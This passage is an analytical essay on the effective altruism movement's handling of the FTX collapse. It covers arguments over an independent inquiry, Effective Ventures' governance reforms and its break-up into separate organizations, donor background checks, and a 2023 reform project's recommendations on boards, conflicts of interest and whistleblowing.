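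Owen Cotton-Barratt, a former trustee of EV UK, suggested reasons a witness might talk to an investigator in the discussion of AnonymousEAForumAccount's review. Witnesses might think that talking would do some good, want the investigator to hear their side, or worry about how a refusal would look. Jason, the lawyer who had earlier explained the legal risks of speaking, replied that the last two motives apply only if other people are talking. If everyone else stays silent, a witness has no rival account to correct, and one more refusal attracts little notice. Jason wrote that in other private investigations somebody usually applies pressure, such as an employer who threatens to fire staff who refuse to cooperate. A few donors could pay for an inquiry, but only the movement's powerful organizations could apply that pressure.

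More witnesses would therefore talk if CEA and Open Philanthropy endorsed an inquiry and asked their staff to help. Robinson treated witnesses' reluctance as a fixed obstacle, although he led one of the organizations best able to reduce it.

The best evidence that an inquiry could learn something new is what Cotton-Barratt wrote about his own hesitation. He said he could speak to several of the open questions but was hesitating because he feared creating unfair trouble for other people, and because he had learned some of what he knew as a trustee and did not think it was his to share. After another member urged him to lean towards openness, he said he would rather give his information to an investigator who would take responsibility for deciding what to publish. People like him may tell an investigator things that they would never post on a forum, even if EV's communications policy allowed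 it.

EV could have made it less risky to speak about FTX. Jason suggested that organizations release former trustees from their duty of confidentiality and promise not to sue anyone for libel over what they said about FTX. He also favored a nearly unconditional offer to pay witnesses' legal fees. Weak lawsuits often work because defendants fear enormous legal bills, so they are much less effective when someone else pays. But he advised against promising to pay damages too, because that would make witnesses more attractive to sue.

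### Anonymous findings and trust

Six months before Robinson published his argument, Bensinger had described a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. An investigator could share sensitive facts privately and publish the broad course of events, along with many of the details, while taking "basic steps to protect the innocent". For example, the investigator could report how many members of the leaders' Slack group had acknowledged the July 2022 warning about a criminal investigation, and whether any had acted on it, without naming them. AnonymousEAForumAccount similarly suggested that learning whether several other EV trustees had shared Kagan's concerns, or none had, would be very informative and need not expose anyone.

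Readers could not check such findings themselves, so they would have to trust the investigator. Shareholders similarly rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing the invoices, because the auditor has professional standards to meet and a reputation to lose. Anonymity would weaken a report on Bankman-Fried and the movement, but would not make it worthless.

Robinson's objection is stronger if an inquiry has to convince everyone that it has uncovered every important mistake. Ben Millwood, who supported further investigation, doubted that any realistic inquiry could do that. Habryka thought an inquiry could be worthwhile without meeting that standard. He seems right, since a report that answered half the open questions would still leave members much better informed.

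### Who could lead it?

The FTX bankruptcy also involved a dispute over who should investigate. The government's bankruptcy watchdog wanted an independent examiner to review the company's affairs, rather than leave the work to an internal investigation (Fortune, 2024). The bankruptcy judge sided with FTX and refused, but an appeals court overruled him in January 2024 and ordered the appointment. No court can appoint an investigator for a social movement, so one of its organizations or donors would have to choose one.

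Cotton-Barratt opposed hiring another law firm. He expected lawyers to ask whether people had kept their legal risk reasonably low, but he thought many of the interesting questions were about good judgment. He preferred somebody from within the movement who had no connection to FTX and did not depend on anyone the report might criticize. He had also liked the idea of several sensible people, some of them outsiders, each writing a postmortem after somebody had gathered the facts.

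AnonymousEAForumAccount proposed Rethink Priorities as the default choice. But a Rethink Priorities board member had warned in 2022 that the organization depended on Open Philanthropy's money, as CEA did, and would struggle to be objective about its funder. According to AnonymousEAForumAccount, a single team at Open Philanthropy provided 80% of CEA's budget in 2023. Most established EA organizations would have the same problem being objective about Open Philanthropy.

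An outsider working with advisers from the movement would avoid much of this difficulty. American air-crash investigators similarly invite the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer to contribute technical knowledge, but write the conclusions themselves. Robinson considered insiders and outsiders separately and did not discuss combining them. He was also willing to rely on an outside law firm's finding that nobody at EV had known about the fraud. Judging whether a leader was careless is harder than establishing what he knew, but a good investigator can report the facts behind a decision and let readers judge it.

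### What it would cost

Robinson used Mintz's bill of more than $750,000 as a guide to the cost. A commenter on Bensinger's question guessed that it would take perhaps 100 interviews and one person-year of work to investigate everything from Bankman-Fried's first conversations with effective altruists as a student to the damage after the collapse. Cotton-Barratt thought a professional investigation could easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

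If an inquiry cost $300,000, including legal advice, that would be less than half of what Mintz charged and about 0.3% of the combined budget of EV's projects, which Robinson put at more than $100 million. The inquiry would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of another loss like EV's $26.8 million repayment by about 1.1 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would reduce the chance by that much, but the cost alone is not a strong objection.

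It is harder to decide whose money to use. A donor who gave to EV for career advice or AI safety courses may not want to pay for a history of its mistakes. Cotton-Barratt suggested raising money specifically for the inquiry, which would also show how much people wanted one. But Ozzie Gooen, who had worked on proposals for reforming EA organizations, pointed out that the movement had no strong source of funding for this kind of work apart from Open Philanthropy.

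### An inquiry without blame

Much of Robinson's argument applies only to an inquiry into who was at fault. A blameless postmortem has to show organizations what to change, but it does not have to convince suspicious outsiders that it has found every guilty person, so anonymous evidence is often good enough. NASA, for example, removes names from pilots' confidential reports before passing on warnings about the hazards they describe.

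In a blameless review of the July 2022 warning, for example, reviewers would ask what the members of the Slack group thought they were supposed to do with it, and whether assessing donors was anyone's job. If each reader had assumed that someone else would follow up, the reviewers could recommend making one person responsible for such warnings, without naming anyone who had ignored the message.

Ben West, the former Alameda employee, gave a better reason than Robinson did to doubt that even this would teach much. He wrote under Kagan's post that a bank would not rely on its executives hearing rumors of fraud, and that its main reform after a fraud would not be to make better use of rumors. He had learned more from collecting data on misconduct at startups and among major philanthropists, and had found it more common than he had assumed. He preferred to look directly for better safeguards.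 For example, companies run by people earning to give could voluntarily pledge to adopt some of the controls that American law requires of public companies.

Habryka wanted an inquiry for almost the same reason. He thought EA leaders were still relying on rumors as their main defense, and that a detailed account of how rumors had failed would persuade them to build something better. West replied that the real obstacles were that few people in the movement knew anything about preventing fraud, and that the usual methods assume a risk manager with formal authority, which nobody has over a loose network of charities and donors.

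West is probably right that an inquiry would do little to help charities detect fraud. But Mathers objected that "rumor" was a misleading word for former colleagues' reports of serious dishonesty they had seen themselves. An inquiry could also examine the charities' decisions about promotion, board seats and budgets, even if no charity could have caught the fraud. Jason argued that "fraud detection" was about the least useful goal for an inquiry. He thought it would be more useful to study either the risk of similar schemes or the movement's general defenses against bad conduct.

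Michael_PJ, another forum member, opposed any further investigation because he thought people already knew roughly what had happened. In his view, probably nobody had been complicit, but some people had made bad decisions or ignored useful rumors. He thought the organizations that had been fooled should work out why, but he did not see why everybody else needed to know. Bensinger had already argued that informal reflection of this kind is unreliable because people ask their friends what happened, rarely check the answers, and are glad to accept a version in which their friends behaved well. Informal reflection also leaves each organization knowing only its own part of the story.

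A blameless postmortem would not fully satisfy Kagan's supporters, because they could not use it to judge whether particular leaders deserved their trust. Mathers wanted to know whether anyone had argued that Bankman-Fried might well be dishonest but was still worth backing publicly. He would see that as a sign of a bad leader, though not as proof that the person should never lead again. Bensinger thought it depended on how strong the evidence against Bankman-Fried had been, since everyone has some chance of being untrustworthy. A leader's board would need names and details to settle such a case, but it could consider them privately.

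### Why nobody started one

Kagan's explanation was that some leaders were "uninterested in reforms or investigations" once the fraud came to light. Bensinger then spoke to someone who had been involved in the movement's response to the collapse, whom he did not name but vouched for as generally honest. This person blamed a lack of time and a long list of practical obstacles:

- A fair inquiry into a sensitive subject is difficult, especially when its scope is vague and it covers several organizations.
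- Law firms are poorly suited to the kind of inquiry that would help.
- Lawyers were telling people not to talk about FTX.
- Some relevant meetings had taken place under confidentiality rules.
- A court could demand an investigator's notes, so nobody could guarantee witnesses' anonymity.

The participant also said that many leaders did not find what had happened very interesting and saw little point in a great effort to learn what they thought they already knew. The participant did not think leaders were trying to protect the movement's reputation, but acknowledged that this information was about a year old.

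A CEA employee later gave Bensinger another reason for CEA's silence. The Charity Commission's inquiry into EV UK was still open in April 2024, and a regulator might read a candid remark written for other effective altruists as an admission of something much worse. Bensinger found CEA's behavior much less mysterious after hearing this, though he thought CEA might be underestimating the harm of staying silent for years. Jason accepted the concern for the British charity but saw no reason for it to prevent an inquiry into other organizations, particularly those outside Britain.

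Habryka disagreed that reputation had little to do with it. He thought leaders set such a high standard for any inquiry largely because a bad one would be embarrassing. He also asked why CEA, if it could not run an inquiry, did not encourage someone else to. Gooen offered a quick guess, which he said was likely to be wrong, that the few people at the top would in effect be investigating each other for the benefit of a community that had little power over them.

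Kagan and the unnamed participant may have been describing the same attitude, since a leader who thinks she already knows what happened will seem uninterested to a colleague who disagrees. The practical obstacles mattered most in the first year. By late May 2024, Mintz had finished its investigation, EV had settled with the estate and the Charity Commission had published its conclusions. If the practical obstacles had been the main ones, leaders should then have become more willing to support an inquiry. But in October, Robinson still opposed one, mainly because he expected it to achieve too little for its cost. His reason fits the participant's account of leaders who thought there was little left to learn, but a wish to avoid embarrassment would have led to the same decision, so it can't be ruled out.

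### What a workable inquiry would need

The estimate of 100 interviews and one person-year is realistic if the investigator works quickly. At a day and a half each, including preparation and notes, 100 interviews would take 150 working days, leaving about 70 for reading documents, checking facts and writing. An inquiry limited to the open questions about EV, CEA and 80,000 Hours would need fewer interviews.

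The investigator could sensibly start with records that do not depend on memory, such as donor checks, board minutes and emails about Bankman-Fried's seat on CEA's board. AnonymousEAForumAccount wanted the investigator to publish the main questions and confidentiality rules beforehand. Cotton-Barratt thought the investigator should also be free to add questions as new facts emerged, and AnonymousEAForumAccount agreed. The report could mention how many people had refused to take part. AnonymousEAForumAccount would also have it name some of them, but only if the investigator had strong reasons to think they were hiding their own bad behavior.

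The hardest part of a public postmortem might be finding someone to organize it. AnonymousEAForumAccount suggested that EV's newer trustees or CEA's community health team could look for an investigator. Cotton-Barratt asked whether anybody had suggested this to them. AnonymousEAForumAccount had not, preferring to first build agreement that an inquiry was needed. Cotton-Barratt thought this was the wrong order, because people who had been close to events would always feel less need for an inquiry, and argued that those who wanted one should find each other and put somebody in charge.

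In August 2024, Evan Gaensbauer, a longtime member of the movement, announced that he would investigate parts of the story himself. He had free time and few conflicts of interest. He also knew people with private information going back to 2018, and he expected that some of them would talk to him but not to most effective altruists. He could interview only people who were willing, and he could not make EV open its files. No EA organization is known to have commissioned a wider inquiry since then.

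## The reform and break-up of Effective Ventures

EV never commissioned the public account its critics wanted, but it changed how it was run and then decided to close. In October 2024 Robinson described the changes and said which he attributed to FTX. Several would have spared EV's projects some of the damage they suffered in 2022, had they been in place earlier. A stricter check on donors, the change meant most directly to guard against another donor like Bankman-Fried, would probably not have exposed him.

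### A charity that outgrew its management

EV UK's income rose from £18.7 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.6 million the year after, according to Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the charity's filings. Its staff grew only from 29 to 49. Some of the £140.6 million may belong to EV US, because EV UK was its sole member until December 2022, but income clearly grew much faster than the staff available to manage it.

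Neither charity had a chief executive. Two boards, with seven volunteer decision-makers between them, ran an organization with one in-house lawyer and a combined budget of more than $100 million. The trustees worked longer hours than most charity trustees do, but they divided those hours among about a dozen projects, so each project got less attention than its own board would have given it. EV also had no rules for what would happen if one project ran out of money or took a risk that endangered the others. This helps explain how some projects spent grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet sent.

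Robinson understands that the boards had begun discussing reforms before FTX failed but had mostly not carried them out. EV might therefore have made some of these changes even if FTX had not failed, though later and more cheaply.

### What changed inside EV

| Change | Problem it addressed | Connection with FTX, according to Robinson |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives for both charities | Volunteer boards were making executive decisions | The collapse prompted it, but it would have been wise anyway |
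| Entirely new boards | Some trustees could not take part in FTX business, and others were exhausted | Partly FTX, partly a misconduct claim and disagreements |
| Financial controls and minimum reserves | Projects had spent money they did not have | EV reviewed its finances because of the collapse |
| Background checks on large donors | It was unclear how much research anyone had done on donors | A direct result |
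| Regular reporting of conflicts of interest | A policy existed, but trustees seldom discussed it | He gives the trustees' FTX roles as an example of the problem |
| Easier whistleblowing | The policy lacked clear procedures, and some staff may not have known about it | He names no specific cause |
| New harassment and misconduct rules | Staff needed more people to report to and a clearer process | None: allegations of sexual misconduct against a trustee prompted them |
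| Formal separation of EV UK and EV US | Regulators could have been confused about who governed what | Indirect: EV was paying more attention to governance |

Howie Lempel became interim chief executive of EV UK in November 2022, and Robinson took the same job at EV US in January 2023. Urgent decisions then needed two people to agree instead of seven, but the boards still met for an hour twice a week for many months. Robinson later became head of CEA while remaining chief executive of EV US, because a long search had failed to find a suitable successor. He would have preferred that two different people hold the jobs, and said he would stay out of decisions where the interests of CEA and EV differed.

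In choosing new trustees, EV gave more weight to experience running organizations and less to philosophy. It asked candidates about conflicts of interest and potential controversies, and let project leaders object to finalists. It also contacted former colleagues whom candidates had not listed as references. These checks might have turned up complaints like those from Alameda, but probably not in time to keep Bankman-Fried off CEA's American board. He joined it in 2016, before Alameda existed, according to a tweet by Kerry Vaughan cited by AnonymousEAForumAccount. CEA would have needed to reassess a sitting trustee when the complaints arrived in 2018.

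The new conflict-of-interest rules apply to sitting trustees, who must disclose relevant conflicts whenever they vote and are reminded each year to report new ones. Robinson found that trustees often recused themselves when no rule required it, and was slightly worried that the boards were losing useful votes. A trustee who had served before the collapse said it had become easier to suggest that a colleague leave the room.

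The rules expose conflicts of interest but do not remove them. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) discloses that one of EV UK's three trustees, Eli Rose, worked for Open Philanthropy and had significant influence over some of its funding for EV's projects. Open Philanthropy supplied £7.1 million (63%) of the £11.2 million in grants and donations that EV UK received that year. Before FTX collapsed, Nick Beckstead had likewise sat on an EV board while working for a major funder. Rose's position is public, and board meetings now open with a request for such disclosures, which is an improvement. Robinson thinks some overlap is unavoidable if trustees are to know the field.

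In response to a failure that had already cost it money, EV set minimum reserves for projects, restricted when they could spend, improved its budgeting and hired more experienced finance staff. EV US also changed auditors. EV UK's policy is to hold at least six months' operating costs in cash and other current assets, after subtracting short-term debts. In June 2025 it had £11.7 million, enough for about 12 months. But nearly all of this was restricted to particular purposes, and about £4 million of it was for EA Funds to give away as grants. The trustees could use only £62,563 as they chose. The reserves could therefore help the projects they belonged to, but EV UK could not use most of them to rescue other projects.

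A reader of Robinson's account pointed out that FTX's money would have been precarious even without a fraud, because it depended on cryptocurrency prices. Ether, one of the largest cryptocurrencies, lost about three-fifths of its market value in the year to November 2022. The reader asked whether EV's new controls could cope if a major donor's support suddenly halved. Another reader replied that no controls help much against a very large and lasting loss of income, and that a charity that could lose half its revenue without serious disruption was probably spending too cautiously or raising money that others could use better. The realistic aim is to give each project enough time to shrink or close without taking money from other projects.

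EV made modest changes to its whistleblowing policy. It made the policy easier to find, named several people to whom staff could report, and let staff write anonymously to the boards. It promised to try to protect their identity but warned that an investigation might reveal it. The Alameda complaints came mainly from people outside EV, who would not have used a staff channel. But a forum commenter quoted by AnonymousEAForumAccount said that some 80,000 Hours employees were among those who had left Alameda and that they had thought Bankman-Fried was a "bad actor". If so, those employees might have given the board a first-hand account if they had had a trusted way to write to it.

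### How Bankman-Fried would have fared in the new donor check

EV now checks the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000 to the charity or one of its projects. In 2021, CEA announced a lower threshold of $20,000 a year, which nominally covered more donors, so the new rule helps only if EV applies it more diligently.

If EV had run this check on Bankman-Fried in early 2022, when the Future Fund opened, his gifts would have been far above the threshold. EV would then have searched for him in World-Check One, a commercial database that relies mainly on legal investigations and reports of misbehavior. The search would probably have found nothing serious, because prosecutors had not yet charged him and the press reported the complaints from Alameda only after FTX failed. The check would have been more useful for screening Ben Delo, a donor who was criminally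 charged before CEA adopted its 2021 rules, because his charges were public.

Robinson thinks EV's current procedures probably would not have discovered the fraud. He believes that would have taken at least a financial audit by experts, which a charity cannot normally demand of a donor's company.

EV also gives more weight to a donor's character than it did before FTX, even when there is no evidence of a crime. It keeps a list of people whose money it will refuse, and at least one project decided not to approach a donor because of the new process. By October 2024, EV had not returned any donations over concerns about a donor's character.

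This check would have mattered in early 2022 only if whoever ran it had learned about the complaints from 2018. Several people close to EV knew of them, but Robinson describes calling former colleagues for new trustees, not for donors. The conflict rules would also have kept MacAskill and Beckstead out of the decision, although they were among the people who knew most about the complaints. EV would have had to ask them what they knew without giving them a vote.

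The person running the check would then have heard mixed accounts, because some of the accusers had changed their minds by early 2022. That person might reasonably have concluded that Bankman-Fried was a risky donor without concluding that EV should refuse him.

Refusing FTX's money would have been a hard decision, as a rough calculation shows. FTX gave the two EV charities $26.8 million in 2022. Suppose the evaluator had known that figure and put the chance of having to return it all at one in five. The expected benefit of accepting it would have been 0.8 × $26.8 million, or about $21.4 million. Refusal would have been better only if the harm accompanying repayment exceeded $21.4 million ÷ 0.2, or about $107 million. EV's own legal and staff costs were surely much lower. The damage to the whole movement or the harm done by making Bankman-Fried look respectable might have been that large,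 but an evaluator at one charity could easily have left both out.

Giving more weight to a donor's character would therefore more likely have led EV to accept the money cautiously than to refuse it. The new financial rules already require some of that caution, such as keeping a reserve, regardless of the donor's character, so they protect better against another FTX than the donor check does.

### Why EV decided to break up

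In November 2023 EV UK's trustees decided to turn all the projects they sponsored into independent organizations. Effective Ventures announced the plan for both charities the next month, as soon as it had settled with the FTX estate, and expected the change to take one to two years. Most of the projects had said they wanted to leave.

The main argument for the break-up was that the projects shared legal risk. Suppose each of 12 projects has a 1% chance per year of legal trouble serious enough to endanger the organization that houses it. If one organization houses all 12, every project is exposed to a yearly risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²), rather than the 1% it would face on its own. Robinson added that an organization holding a lot of money attracts lawsuits, and that one doing many different things gives more people a reason to sue.

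The projects also wanted different things. Some depended on publicity and were happy to be associated with effective altruism, while others did little public work and did not use the label, so compromises annoyed them in different ways. EV had not told projects when they joined how much risk it would accept, and its new rules took them by surprise. Independent projects could set their own rules and have boards dedicated to them.

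The argument is convincing for lawsuits, but less so for other risks the projects share. Breaking up does not reduce their reliance on Open Philanthropy, and they still draw trustees from the same small group of people. When 80,000 Hours announced its new boards, their members included CEA's chief operating officer, EV's general counsel and an Open Philanthropy employee. Another scandal involving a leading donor could hurt many of these organizations at once, even though a creditor of one could no longer easily claim another's money.

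Separation was also expensive. Open Philanthropy gave EV UK $460,000 towards CEA's departure (Open Philanthropy, *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs*, 2024) and made another grant to EV US for the same purpose. CEA's operations team grew from five people to 16 during 2025 as it took over work that EV had done. 80,000 Hours set up both a registered charity and a nonprofit company, because a charity alone would have restricted its work and donations to a company alone would have been taxed less favorably.

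Small projects find such work harder, and EV stopped accepting new projects. Robinson still thinks young projects need an organization to house them. He would rather someone started a new organization than repaired EV, partly because a better design might avoid having two boards and two chief executives.

### What remains of EV in late 2026

Giving What We Can left in August 2024. EV UK's accounts give the dates for most of the others.

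| Project | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | Independent since 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Independent since 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought, which studies how to prepare for very advanced AI | Independent since 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | Left on 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial, which runs a research program for teenagers | Independent since 11 April 2025 |
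| BlueDot Impact, Longview Philanthropy and the magazine Asterisk | Had left by early 2026 |
| EA Funds, which makes grants | Merged with CEA on 1 July 2025 |
| Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford | Closed; EV UK sold the building in November 2025 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Still inside EV in early 2026 |

EV UK lost more on Wytham Abbey than on FTX's failure, at least on its balance sheet. The charity bought the building in April 2022 and later tried to sell it for what it had paid, but eventually accepted £6 million. It recorded a loss of £8.6 million, more than twice what it had repaid to the FTX estate. Effective Ventures attributed the lower price to a weaker property market. The checks on donors prompted by FTX would not have prevented this loss.

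CEA had announced its own plan to leave EV in January 2024. Two years later it was the only project still in EV, according to *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), a progress report by Robinson and CEA's chief of staff. The move had taken longer than planned, and they now hoped to complete it in early to mid-2026. A reader asked why CEA should leave when it had EV to itself. The reply was that EV's structure required two chief executives, one in each country, while CEA's new structure would need only one.

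In August 2026 *Effective Ventures Foundation USA Inc*, EV US's page on a donation website, still described CEA as "spinning out" and directed donors to a separate CEA organization. That suggests the move was well advanced, but CEA is not known to have announced that it is complete. EV UK remains a registered charity with three trustees. It has said it expects to wind down in 2026 or later, and its auditor noted that the charity no longer prepares its accounts on the assumption that it will continue operating. EV allowed at most two years for the break-up, so it has taken at least several months longer than planned.

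### Was it "institutional reform"?

On 28 March 2024, the day Bankman-Fried was sentenced, the Washington Post published an opinion article by Robinson, "Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who wasn't" (linked in *Repost*, a forum post by Foulkes (2024)). Robinson wrote that his organization had responded with reflection and "institutional reform", citing the Mintz investigation, better checks on donors, new conflict-of-interest policies and "replacing leadership on the board and the staff".

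In a comment on *Recent and upcoming media related to EA*, a post by Emma of CEA's communications team, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said the article "rings quite hollow" and went through Robinson's examples. He thought the investigation had hindered reflection more than it had helped, and as far as he knew, nobody in the leadership had been fired over FTX. He thought trustees had left mostly because of burnout and stress, and he considered Beckstead's departure a loss. He said the conflict-of-interest policy might be a real reform, but he had not seen it.

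Habryka's deeper objection was that these changes did not address why a man driven largely by the movement's ideas had built a company on fraud. He argued that FTX's customers would have lost just as much if it had never given CEA a dollar. By that standard, checking donors and closing EV hardly matter, since neither would have stopped Bankman-Fried from founding FTX.

Another commenter agreed that the movement should study its part in FTX's creation, but thought checks on donors still had some value. The commenter argued that although nobody can stop people from twisting ideas to justify a crime, people have less reason to commit fraud in order to give if they expect charities to refuse suspicious money, and perhaps to discover where it came from. Habryka found this argument very weak. It is weak in the case of a donor like Bankman-Fried, who also wanted money for investments and political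 influence, and who would probably have passed EV's check.

A former EV trustee defended the reforms on different grounds, arguing that most outsiders read very little about any charity and want some sign that its leaders do not simply do favors for friends or take whatever money is easiest to get. Clear policies and an outside investigation, the trustee said, give them that sign. Habryka answered that reforms should make outsiders' beliefs more accurate, and should alarm them if another disaster is likely. He thought EV's changes were designed mainly to reassure people. The former trustee still considered the investigation worthwhile, but admitted that the article was "slightly disingenuous".

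Robinson's later account supports part of this criticism. He said trustees had left because of recusals, burnout, a misconduct claim, and disagreements with EV's board and the movement's leaders. The disagreements were presumably those of Rebecca Kagan, who thought the leaders had too little interest in reform. AnonymousEAForumAccount therefore considers it misleading to present the board changes as reform. It is fair to count the new way of choosing trustees as a reform, but not the departures that created the vacancies.

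The claim about staff is easier to defend if it refers to EV as a whole. EV appointed its first chief executives and hired experienced finance staff and a full-time legal team. Robinson says it wanted some of these people partly because they had no attachment to the old ways. But readers of the Washington Post would probably have thought the claim meant that the people responsible for mistakes over FTX had lost their jobs.

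One commenter asked for "reform-with-receipts", meaning enough published detail for outsiders to judge the changes. Robinson supplied much of that detail seven months after the article, including weaknesses. EV had made substantial changes to how it protects itself as a charity, but most of them were single-loop learning in Argyris and Schön's terms. The decision to break up went further, because EV gave up the assumption that housing so many projects together was worth the risk.

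### Robinson's lessons, and a disagreement about experts

Robinson concluded that other organizations should take governance and legal compliance seriously, decide openly how much risk to accept, value professional experience more, choose outside lawyers carefully, prepare for crises, communicate early, and hire before they are desperate.

Robinson was struck by how little of his time went on FTX itself, such as the settlement, and how much went on finding trustees and managers whom EV should already have had. He compares the delay in hiring to a debt that EV had to repay at the worst moment, because outside lawyers charge more than in-house ones, and more still when a client needs them immediately. Some colleagues argued that they were too busy to hire, but he now thinks they should have let some urgent problems wait. One member of the team left during a lull in early 2023, thinking the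 worst was over, and new problems arose almost at once.

Robinson's most disputed advice is about experience. He thinks EA organizations often prefer intelligence and shared values to professional training. He would hire an experienced accountant, since good accounting methods already exist and a clever amateur is unlikely to improve on them. But he thinks someone who decides which causes deserve money needs to share the organization's values. He places legal work between these two cases, and recommends in-house lawyers who understand the organization's aims well enough to question the specialists it hires.

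Two people familiar with EV's troubles had each tested a similar idea and reported the results beneath his account. One had wanted EV to hire more outside experts, and made a spreadsheet of the major problems he knew about to support his argument. He was dismayed to find that outsiders had done better than effective altruists in some cases and worse in about as many. The second did a similar exercise and found equally mixed results, with striking examples on both sides. Neither published the cases, although one reader asked for them.

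Another commenter questioned the comparison, arguing that if EV called in experts only after insiders had created a mess, the experts were working within a system built for a different approach. The commenter compared them to a football player who joins a team trained for tactics that do not suit him. The experts' results would be weak evidence of what experts might have achieved if EV had hired them earlier.

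Robinson replied that he was recommending a shift in emphasis, because EV and many similar organizations had emphasized shared values too much, and that it was hard to know in advance which jobs need which quality. The spreadsheets do not disprove that, but they are a good reason not to treat "hire more professionals" as a proven lesson of FTX. The case for hiring professionals is strongest in finance, where EV's projects had spent money they had not received and an experienced finance director would have had a good chance of stopping them.

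## Reform proposals for other organizations and what was adopted

EV's reforms applied only to EV. In June 2023, Lewars guessed in *Open Board recruitment should be a norm* that an audit of EA organizations' boards would rate most of them "amber" or "red" against ordinary standards of governance. He thought better governance would almost certainly have made the movement's scandals less damaging, though he did not claim it would have prevented them. The main attempt to help all these organizations at once was a three-person project that could recommend changes but not require them.

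### The 2023 reform project

Julia Wise of CEA's community health team outlined the idea for a reform task force in December 2022, a month after FTX failed. Ozzie Gooen, who ran a small research institute, and Sam Donald, a strategy fellow at Open Philanthropy, joined her. In April 2023, Wise and Gooen announced in *Seeking expertise to improve EA organizations* that the task force would sort through proposed reforms and recommend the best. They said it would not be a retrospective on FTX.

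The project's approach made the work manageable, but it meant recommending remedies without first establishing what had gone wrong. Some remedies, such as a written policy on harassment, are worth having in any case. But the project could not show which of its proposals would have changed how charities dealt with Bankman-Fried.

Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries, including board members from inside and outside the movement, current and former leaders, and specialists in subjects such as whistleblowing. She also cataloged nearly every forum post and comment on reform from the previous year, and Donald compiled a separate list for Open Philanthropy. About a dozen other people gave advice. The work took roughly two person-months, most of it Wise's.

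That November, Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023) reported in *Project on organizational reforms in EA* that they had found few clearly beneficial reforms, because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a reform would help or do harm. Wise recalled that she and Gooen disagreed mainly about centralization, which he favored more. She suspected this was because he had worked at small organizations and she at a larger one. Finding more funders who shared the movement's aims seemed more clearly beneficial, but harder.

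### What the project recommended

The project's advice for boards covered basics that many organizations probably already accepted. It said that trustees should expect to spend at least two hours a month on the role once an organization has about five staff, and that they should serve fixed terms so that the board regularly considers whether each of them should stay. Bankman-Fried reportedly joined CEA's American board in 2016. With two-year terms, his seat would have come up for renewal in 2018, the year of the Alameda split, and the board would have reviewed it without anyone having to raise an awkward subject.

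Wise and Gooen also warned against giving one person roles at several EA organizations. People may hesitate to criticize someone who could affect their chances of getting a job or grant at any of those organizations, and a scandal involving that person affects all of them. But they thought it was more dangerous for a charity to rely on a single funder than to have that funder's employee on its board, since the funder can force out the charity's leader by threatening to stop its grants.

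*COI policies for grantmakers* (Wise, 2023) argued that ordinary workplace rules on conflicts of interest (COIs) were not enough for grantmakers. Those rules cover an employee who hires his brother's company, but not one whose whole social circle sees him as a source of money. Wise suggested that grantmakers disclose friendships with applicants and step aside from decisions when the tie is closer. Those who stepped aside could still tell colleagues what they knew about a project without voting on it. She also suggested that organizations publish their policies so that applicants can notice a breach.

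The guidance on whistleblowing is more relevant to the early warnings. *Resource on whistleblowing and other ways of escalating concerns* (Wise, 2023) advises every organization to promise not to punish staff for reports made in good faith, and to keep that promise informally too. It lists places to take a complaint, such as the board, a funder, a government agency or the press. Wise also passed on a warning from someone who had investigated corruption that a crooked organization may welcome an internal report because it then knows whom to fire.

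Wise found that the law offers little help to people like those who left Alameda. None of the whistleblowing laws she looked at appeared to protect someone who reports on an organization they do not work for. Nor did any appear to protect a person's reputation in the movement or their chances of a grant, except perhaps from a former employer that makes grants. Reputation and grants were mainly what a former Alameda employee would have risked by complaining about Bankman-Fried in 2021. Wise wanted the movement to ensure that retaliation damaged an organization's reputation, but admitted that it was hard to say how.

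A commenter on the forum version of the guidance agreed that the movement had missed Bankman-Fried's conduct, but thought that false allegations had also hurt some people and organizations. He worried that paying whistleblowers could encourage more false allegations, and urged anyone who judges such complaints to get serious training first.

The project also collected advice from about eight people who had been staff or board members at organizations whose leadership had gone badly wrong. One described a whistleblowing policy that staff could hardly use against their leader, because the leader controlled the process. At another organization, the leader decided important matters in private conversations and the board merely approved the decisions. Their advice included anonymous staff surveys that go straight to the board, and an agreement between co-founders about what happens if they fall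 out. Alameda's managers apparently had no workable agreement of that kind when they tried to buy Bankman-Fried out in 2018.

### The projects nobody had time for

*Further possible projects on EA reform* (Wise and Gooen, 2023) lists about 20 ideas, most of them too large for the project. Wise roughly rated how much good each could do if it went well, and how hard it would be. The table shows some of her ratings.

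| Proposal | What it would involve | Wise's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Standing investigation team | Vetting donors and looking into fraud or serious misconduct at EA organizations | Bigger benefit, harder |
| Risk management | Monitoring dangers that several organizations share | Bigger benefit, harder |
| Operations support | Helping small organizations with legal and staffing matters | Bigger benefit, easier |
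| FTX investigation | Finding out how people and organizations could have handled FTX better | Medium benefit, harder |
| Alternative to CEA's community health team | Handling complaints about that team, or about leaders of EV and Open Philanthropy | Medium benefit, easier |
| Whistleblowing resources | Telling people where they can report problems | Medium benefit, easier |
| Advice on boards | Collecting and passing on good practice | Smaller benefit |

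The project completed the last two. Two person-months were enough to write guidance, but an investigation team would need permanent staff, funding and organizations willing to share their records.

A standing investigation team was the proposal most likely to have changed how charities treated Bankman-Fried. Unlike EV's new donor check, a shared team could have kept a record of the Alameda complaints and warned every charity he later approached. Wise and Gooen suggested first estimating how likely such a team would have been to detect past problems, and staffing it with people who knew law, forensic accounting or the movement. They also considered how to get organizations to cooperate, perhaps by having others refuse to work with any that didn't.

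Such a team would make mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that one major donor in 100 is committing serious fraud, and that the team flags half of the fraudsters and 5% of the honest donors. Only about 9% of flagged donors would be fraudsters (0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0495)), so a charity that refused everyone flagged would turn away about ten honest donors for each fraudster. But a flagged donor would still be about nine times as likely as the average donor to be a fraudster, which is a good reason to keep a larger reserve and avoid promoting the donor publicly.

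### Insiders without authority

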